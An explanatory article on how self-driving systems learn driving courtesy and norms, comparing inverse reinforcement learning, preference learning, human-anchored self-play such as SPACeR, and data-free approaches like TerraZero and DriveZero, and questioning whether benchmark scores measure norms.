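An angle φ of 0 degrees describes a selfish driver, 45 degrees a driver who weighs their own and others' interests equally, and 90 degrees a complete altruist. The car estimates each driver's angle from how they move and plans accordingly. On the NGSIM recordings, estimating the angle reduced errors in predicting drivers' paths by 25%. Better prediction should help a car merge or turn across traffic, but it does not measure whether people find the car considerate.

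Courteous drivers still need a convention for who goes first. If each driver in the junction game cares only about the other's payoff, the game still has the same two stable conventions. Without a convention, altruism can make matters worse. Suppose each driver chooses at random, going just often enough that the other does equally well by going or waiting. Two selfish drivers then both wait in 83% of encounters, while two altruists both wait in 91%, because each holds back for the other.

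A courtesy term also needs an estimate of what the other driver wants. Leaving a large gap helps a driver who wants to merge but annoys one behind who is in a hurry. All three studies used human driving data, either to fit such estimates or to test them, so they do not show that a designer could define courtesy from first principles.

### The careful and competent driver in law

Some laws avoid having to describe good driving by referring to human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The Act does not list everything that such drivers do. Polanyi observed that definitions ultimately rely on pointing at examples and leave the learner, in this case the engineer, to work out what the examples have in common.

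Engineers may find this frustrating. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, 2021) quotes an engineer who had tried to show that his robot cars obeyed the law and found the law incomplete. He complained that people often settled questions such as who was liable for a crash only after the event, and that a robotic car could not work like that: "Tell me in advance!" A reward function has to return a number at every step, so its designers cannot leave it to a court to decide afterwards what a careful driver would have done.

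Regulators have turned part of the standard into numbers. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, includes a model of a competent and careful driver for cases such as another vehicle cutting in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car travels 23 metres before the brakes come on. The model covers the physical skills of reacting and braking, but not who should go first at a junction, which seldom comes up on the roads where the regulation applies.

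## Learning driving norms from people

A designer who cannot write down how drivers settle who goes first can still collect evidence of how they do it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from recordings of what drivers did. Preference learning fits a reward to people's choices between pairs of drives, which they can make without explaining why. A third method, the human anchor, leaves the reward simple and pulls the policy towards a model of human driving during training.

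### Inferring a reward from recorded driving

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain someone's driving. The designer lists features of a drive, such as time lost and hard braking, and the algorithm finds a weight for each.

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used human demonstrations to teach a program to drive on a simulated motorway. It learned five driving styles from about two minutes of demonstration each, including one that avoided other cars and one that hit as many as possible. For each style, the program searched for a policy with the same average features as the demonstrator, such as the share of time in each lane. A policy that matches these averages gets the same return as the demonstrator under any weighting of the features, so the designer doesn't need to know the demonstrator's weighting.

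People are inconsistent, though, and no weighting makes every recorded choice the best one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore assumed only that people choose better drives more often:

P(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z

Here ξ is a drive, f(ξ) its feature totals and w the weights. Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over every possible drive from the same start, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A drive worth one point more is about 2.7 times as likely. As *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains, this distribution is the most random one that still reproduces the human feature averages, so it adds as few assumptions as possible to the data. Training adjusts the weights until the model's feature averages match the human ones. If people brake hard less often than the model predicts, for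 example, the algorithm lowers the weight on hard braking.

No computer can sum over every possible drive, so *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sums over a limited number of generated trajectories that start from the same state as the human driver's.

The method worked early on for predicting route choices. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues used more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers to predict a driver's next turn, route and destination. In 2015, Markus Kuderer and colleagues applied the method to driving style, fitting weights for features such as acceleration, jerk and distance to other cars so that an automated car could reproduce one person's motorway driving.

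### Many rewards fit the same driving

Suppose a driver approaching a queue can brake early at 1 m/s², which loses 2 seconds, or brake late at 3 m/s², which loses no time. The reward deducts *a* points per second lost and *b* points per m/s² of braking. If the driver brakes early 80% of the time, the formula implies that braking early is worth ln 4, or about 1.39 points, more than braking late. So *b* must be about 0.69 greater than *a*, but the driver's choices don't determine either value on its own.

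| *a* (time lost) | *b* (braking) | Brakes early if it loses 2 s | Brakes early if it loses 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.19 | 80% | 60% |
| 5.00 | 5.69 | 80% | 0.02% |
| −0.35 | 0.35 | 80% | 89% |

All three rewards fit the data perfectly, but their predictions differ widely once early braking loses 4 seconds. The last one rewards the driver for losing time, and training produces it if both weights start at zero.

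Recordings of more varied situations would rule out most of these rewards, but never all. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls inferring a reward from behaviour ill-posed because infinitely many rewards could explain what an expert does. Adding a potential-based shaping reward never changes which policy is best, so we cannot tell from watching a perfect driver whether their reward contains one. The maximum-entropy formula cannot distinguish between the rewards in the 2-second column either, because it gives the same probabilities under each.

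The ambiguity does little harm when the fitted reward is used only to reproduce familiar driving, but it matters when a designer uses that reward in a new city or at a new kind of junction. Being able to use it in new settings is the main reason to learn a reward instead of copying the driver.

A second limitation is that the algorithm can only weight the features on its list. If the list has no feature for another driver's offer to wait, the algorithm will attribute the recorded driver's response to other features, such as speed or distance. A neural network can learn its own features, but then even more reward functions fit the same recordings.

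### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In preference learning, people watch pairs of short drives and choose the better one. Designers usually model these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

R is the total reward that a model gives to a drive. This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two drives to choose from.

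Suppose two cars meet in a street narrowed by parked vehicles. In drive A the automated car pulls in and waits, and in drive B it goes first and makes the other car brake. An untrained reward model assigns R(A) = 0.5 and R(B) = 1.0, and so predicts that 38% of people will prefer A. If 75 out of 100 people choose A, training raises R(A) and lowers R(B) until R(A) is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1. People don't have to explain why they prefer A. But their choices alone don't show the reason, so if the drive in which the car waits is also the slower one in every pair, the model may learn to reward slowness.

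Comparisons take time, so the choice of pairs matters. In a 2017 study of simulated driving, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues picked each pair so that the answer would rule out as many of the remaining weightings as possible.

The formula determines only differences in reward between clips, so if every clip lasts five seconds, adding 1 point per second to the reward changes none of the predictions. But an agent trained on that reward would gain by prolonging its drives, like the car that collects a lane-centre bonus while standing still. Clips of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so a designer usually needs to add a separate collision penalty.

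Pooling answers from different cities can erase a local convention. Suppose 90% of people in one city prefer the car to wait in the narrow street, and 10% do in another. With equal numbers from each city, the average is 50%, so the fitted rewards for waiting and not waiting are equal, even though 90% of people within each city agree on what the car should do.

*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) mentions two ways of using preferences to improve a traffic model already trained on recordings. Yulong Cao and colleagues (2024) used feedback from people. Ran Tian and Kratarth Goel (2025) instead ranked the model's own trajectories by how well they matched recorded human driving, then trained the model on the rankings. This makes preference learning much cheaper, but the rankings add no human judgement of whether the recorded driving was good.

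### Anchoring self-play to human driving

Both methods so far produce a reward. Daphne Cornelisse and colleagues (June 2026, revised October), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, instead keep a very simple reward and use human driving elsewhere in training. An agent earns 1 point for coming within 2 metres of its goal, loses 1 point for colliding or leaving the road, and gets nothing otherwise. As the junction game showed, such a reward cannot determine which convention the agents adopt.

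The anchor is a network that predicts a human driver's next movement. It learned from 200 nine-second recordings, 30 minutes in total, in which expert drivers drove Waymo vehicles by hand. The anchor drives badly on its own. In replayed traffic, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes.

Self-play then trains a second network, the policy, to maximise

J − λ KL(τ ‖ π), with KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a) ln[τ(a) / π(a)].

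J is the ordinary PPO objective, and τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the policy give to action a. The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move further apart. The weight λ is 0.075. The algorithm averages the penalty over the situations the policy encounters during self-play, so the anchor influences the policy even in situations where no human was recorded.

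Suppose the anchor waits at a certain junction 90% of the time and goes 10% of the time:

| How often the policy waits | KL divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 0.29 |

These penalties are small, but they are enough to decide between two conventions that earn the same return. Where the anchor would crash, the reward favors a different action. This probably explains how a policy can learn from the anchor without driving as poorly as it does.

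The agents practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues compared them with unanchored self-play agents and with SMART, an imitation model that another team trained on 52 days of recordings.

| Test | Self-play alone | With the 30-minute anchor | Imitation, 52 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
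| The same, in the 200 most interactive scenes | 4.9% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 | 0.755 |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made them milder. In 10,000 scenes, at-fault collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph fell from about 50 to one. The advantage over imitation is less certain because, although large across all scenes, it almost disappears in the 200 where vehicles' paths cross most. Conventions should matter most in those scenes.

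The anchored agents also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6% for the unanchored agents. The combined failure rate, counting at-fault collisions and road departures, was 2.7% without the anchor and 2.1% with it, a much smaller improvement than for collisions alone. Some of the departures may not be real errors, because the human recordings also left the road in 1.2% of cases when the researchers converted them into the simulator's fixed set of movements.

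### Replayed traffic as a proxy for people

Replayed vehicles cannot react to the agent, so they cannot go first because it yields or stop waiting because it is slow. Suppose the Waymo driver went first at a junction in the recording while another car waited. If the agent waits instead, the other car still waits, then sets off at the recorded moment even if the agent has just started to move. The test counts only collisions in which the agent drives into a vehicle ahead of it. This removes some unfair cases, but Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that some vehicles still cut in too suddenly for any driver to avoid them.

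Replay also favours agents that move like the recorded driver, because everyone else in the scene had adjusted to that driver. Self-play agents without the anchor finished their drives in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored agents. They were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the recorded driver, and the anchor reduced this to 5.6 metres. Part of the fall in collisions may therefore come from driving at a human pace. Testing an unanchored agent held to the same speeds would show how large that part is.

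Another of the study's experiments shows that replay can be misleading. Agents trained directly against replayed vehicles had at-fault collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, fewer than the anchored agents. When copies of themselves drove the other vehicles, the rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%, because they had learned to avoid traffic that never reacts.

The evidence that the anchored agents learned norms comes mostly from videos, in which they left larger gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions. The study has no count of how often the car with priority went first. It seems unlikely that the agents could learn much about priority from 30 minutes of recordings, since many of the Waymo scenes involve no real interaction and only a few of the 200 can have shown, say, a four-way stop. Increasing the recordings to 30 hours left the overall collision rate about the same. Anchored agents may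 mainly learn pace and spacing, which every recording shows.

### A larger anchor in SPACeR

Chang and colleagues' system, SPACeR, uses a much larger anchor, trained on the Waymo dataset. The anchor observes the whole scene, while each agent observes only its own surroundings. SPACeR adds a reward for each action proportional to the logarithm of the probability the anchor assigns to it. It also penalises KL divergence between the policy and the anchor, taken in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ τ).

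The direction matters when people handle the same situation in different ways. Suppose half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and the agent nearly always passes on the left. SPACeR's penalty cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, because the agent is doing something that people often do. Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty grows without limit as the agent's probability of passing on the right approaches zero. SPACeR's penalty therefore lets an agent settle on one human habit, while Cornelisse and colleagues' penalty pushes it to keep the whole range of human behavior.

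In SPACeR's tests, most of the improvement in realism came from the KL penalty. Adding only the reward for likely actions did not improve realism. With the KL penalty in place, the researchers could remove the reward for reaching the goal, and realism rose slightly. The quality of the anchor mattered surprisingly little. Agents trained with an anchor that scored only 0.64 for realism still scored 0.73.

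The table gives the results *TerraZero* reports for simulated vehicles on Waymo scenes. The last column is the average distance from the recorded path in the closest of 32 attempts.

| Method | Realism | Collisions | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.710 | 3.8% | 12.7 m |
| Self-play with a small anchor | 0.716 | 4.4% | 12.3 m |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 3.6% | 4.1 m |
| *TerraZero* | 0.740 | 0.6% | 6.1 m |
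| CAT-K, an imitation model | 0.766 | 6.0% | 1.5 m |

SPACeR made the vehicles' movements much more humanlike but hardly any safer. The small anchor, an earlier version of the method by Cornelisse and a co-author, achieved very little here. This suggests that its success in 2026 also depended on other things, such as far longer training.

Realism is also an imperfect measure of norms. Chang and colleagues found that a car received a low map score for driving legally straight on where the recorded car had turned into a car park. If sensor noise makes a recorded car appear to hit something, agents that repeat the collision score higher on the metric.

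### Learning without human trajectories

Without using any recorded driving, *TerraZero* almost matched SPACeR's realism for vehicles, which is a serious challenge to the case for human data. It was further behind for pedestrians and cyclists, scoring 0.688 to SPACeR's 0.729. The company Applied Intuition published the system in July 2026. It takes only maps from driving recordings, places vehicles and goals at random, and adds scripted road users such as jaywalkers, parked cars and cautious or assertive drivers. Each agent also gets its own random reward weights, as in Gigaflow.

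Its policies even learned to drive on the left in cities with left-hand traffic, although no one had shown them how. The map records each lane's direction, and the reward penalises driving against it. So designers can supply some conventions without demonstrations, as long as the map already includes them.

Copying people also has drawbacks, because drivers speed, follow too closely and roll through stop signs, and a human anchor does not separate these habits from courtesy. An anchored agent will probably unlearn the faults that its reward penalises and keep the rest. If the reward covers only arriving, colliding and leaving the road, nothing discourages the agent from copying a driver who speeds without crashing. On nuPlan's Val14 test, a set of 14 common kinds of scene, replayed human driving scored 96.5 for obeying speed limits, while *TerraZero* scored 99.3.

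*DriveZero* (2026), which the car maker Xiaomi published in September, makes the same case more directly. It first trains a policy by reinforcement learning in simulated nuPlan scenes, then trains a camera-based model to copy that policy instead of human drivers. The first policy scored higher than the human recordings on all the nuPlan tests. The table shows its results on Val14.

| Who drives the car | Other vehicles replay recordings | Other vehicles react |
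|---|---|---|
| Human, replayed | 93.5 | 80.3 |
| *DriveZero*'s policy | 95.2 | 94.3 |
| *TerraZero* | Not reported | 94.2 |

*DriveZero* trains "without human trajectories" but still uses human data. Its 922,703 starting scenes come from recordings, and its training goals are places that the recorded driver later reached. In half of the simulated worlds, the surrounding traffic replays human driving. The agent never has to imitate a person, but it can learn from this traffic when people tend to go and when they wait.

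The camera model scored slightly higher on NAVSIM when it learned from human paths (93.9) than when it learned from the policy's paths to the same goals (93.6). Training on the policy's paths gave a better score, 94.4, only when the researchers also had the policy drive to other goals from the same starting points. A recording of human driving cannot provide those extra examples.

### Do these scores measure norms?

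The largest gap in the nuPlan table, 14 points, is mostly an artefact. The human driving is identical in both columns, but its score falls from 93.5 to 80.3 when the other vehicles react. They no longer move as they did in the recording, and the replayed driver cannot respond as a live driver would. The first column is a fairer comparison, and the lead there is less than two points.

On NAVSIM, the best camera model in *DriveZero* scored 95.3 and the human drivers 94.8. The humans had perfect scores for avoiding at-fault collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time to collision, while the model scored slightly lower on all three. The model scored higher on progress, at 92.5 compared with 87.5. The paper illustrates this with scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead is clear. Some of those drivers may have been inattentive. Others may have been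 letting someone go first, but both would get the same progress score.

The clearest evidence comes from red lights. The nuPlan score does not count red-light violations, and the policy with the winning scores had no reward for obeying lights. When Xiaomi's researchers added such a reward in a separate, smaller experiment, violations in scenes where the human driver had obeyed the light fell from 3.88% to 2.03%, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. A high nuPlan score is therefore poor evidence that a car follows subtler rules.

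The nuPlan benchmark also cannot distinguish between conventions for giving way. Its reactive vehicles follow a simple rule that mainly adjusts their speed to whatever is ahead. *DriveZero* reports that adding self-play brought almost no benefit on nuPlan and attributes this to the benchmark, which does not reward more natural interaction. Xiaomi still used self-play for its real test vehicles, because neither replayed nor rule-based traffic responds as real drivers do. *TerraZero* adds that a policy can also score well on Val14 by driving far more cautiously than people do.

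These results show that agents can avoid collisions, make progress and obey speed limits without copying anyone, but not whether other drivers would find the agents predictable. Testing this would require people to drive the other cars, at least in a simulator, while researchers record who gave way and whether both sides expected it.

### What designers still write by hand

Every one of these methods still depends on choices that a designer makes in advance.

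| Method | What people supply | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Recorded drives | The list of features |
| Preference learning | Choices between drives | The drives to compare, and usually a collision penalty |
| Self-play with a 30-minute anchor | 200 short recordings | Rewards for arriving, colliding and leaving the road; the weight of the KL penalty |
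| SPACeR | A large set of recordings, used to train the anchor | Penalties of 0.75 for colliding and for leaving the road; the weights of the anchor's two terms |
| *DriveZero* | Starting scenes, goals and some of the traffic | Penalties for colliding and leaving the road, a bonus for arriving, and a product of six factors for lane crossing, lane position, kerbs, comfort, time to collision and speeding |
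| *TerraZero* | No driving, only maps | A reward like Gigaflow's, ranges for its weights, and scripts for other road users |

Human driving data replaced many of the reward terms for style and lane position, but all the systems anchored to that data kept the penalties for collisions and leaving the road. Recordings of competent drivers contain almost no crashes, so an agent cannot learn from those recordings how much worse a crash is than a delay.

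The designer also decides what the agent can observe. In the study by Cornelisse and colleagues, the agents observe lanes, road edges and nearby road users, but not traffic lights. The recorded drivers stopped at red lights, so the anchor learned from data in which drivers sometimes stopped at junctions for a reason missing from its inputs. More recordings would not teach it the rule unless the simulator also added the lights to those inputs.
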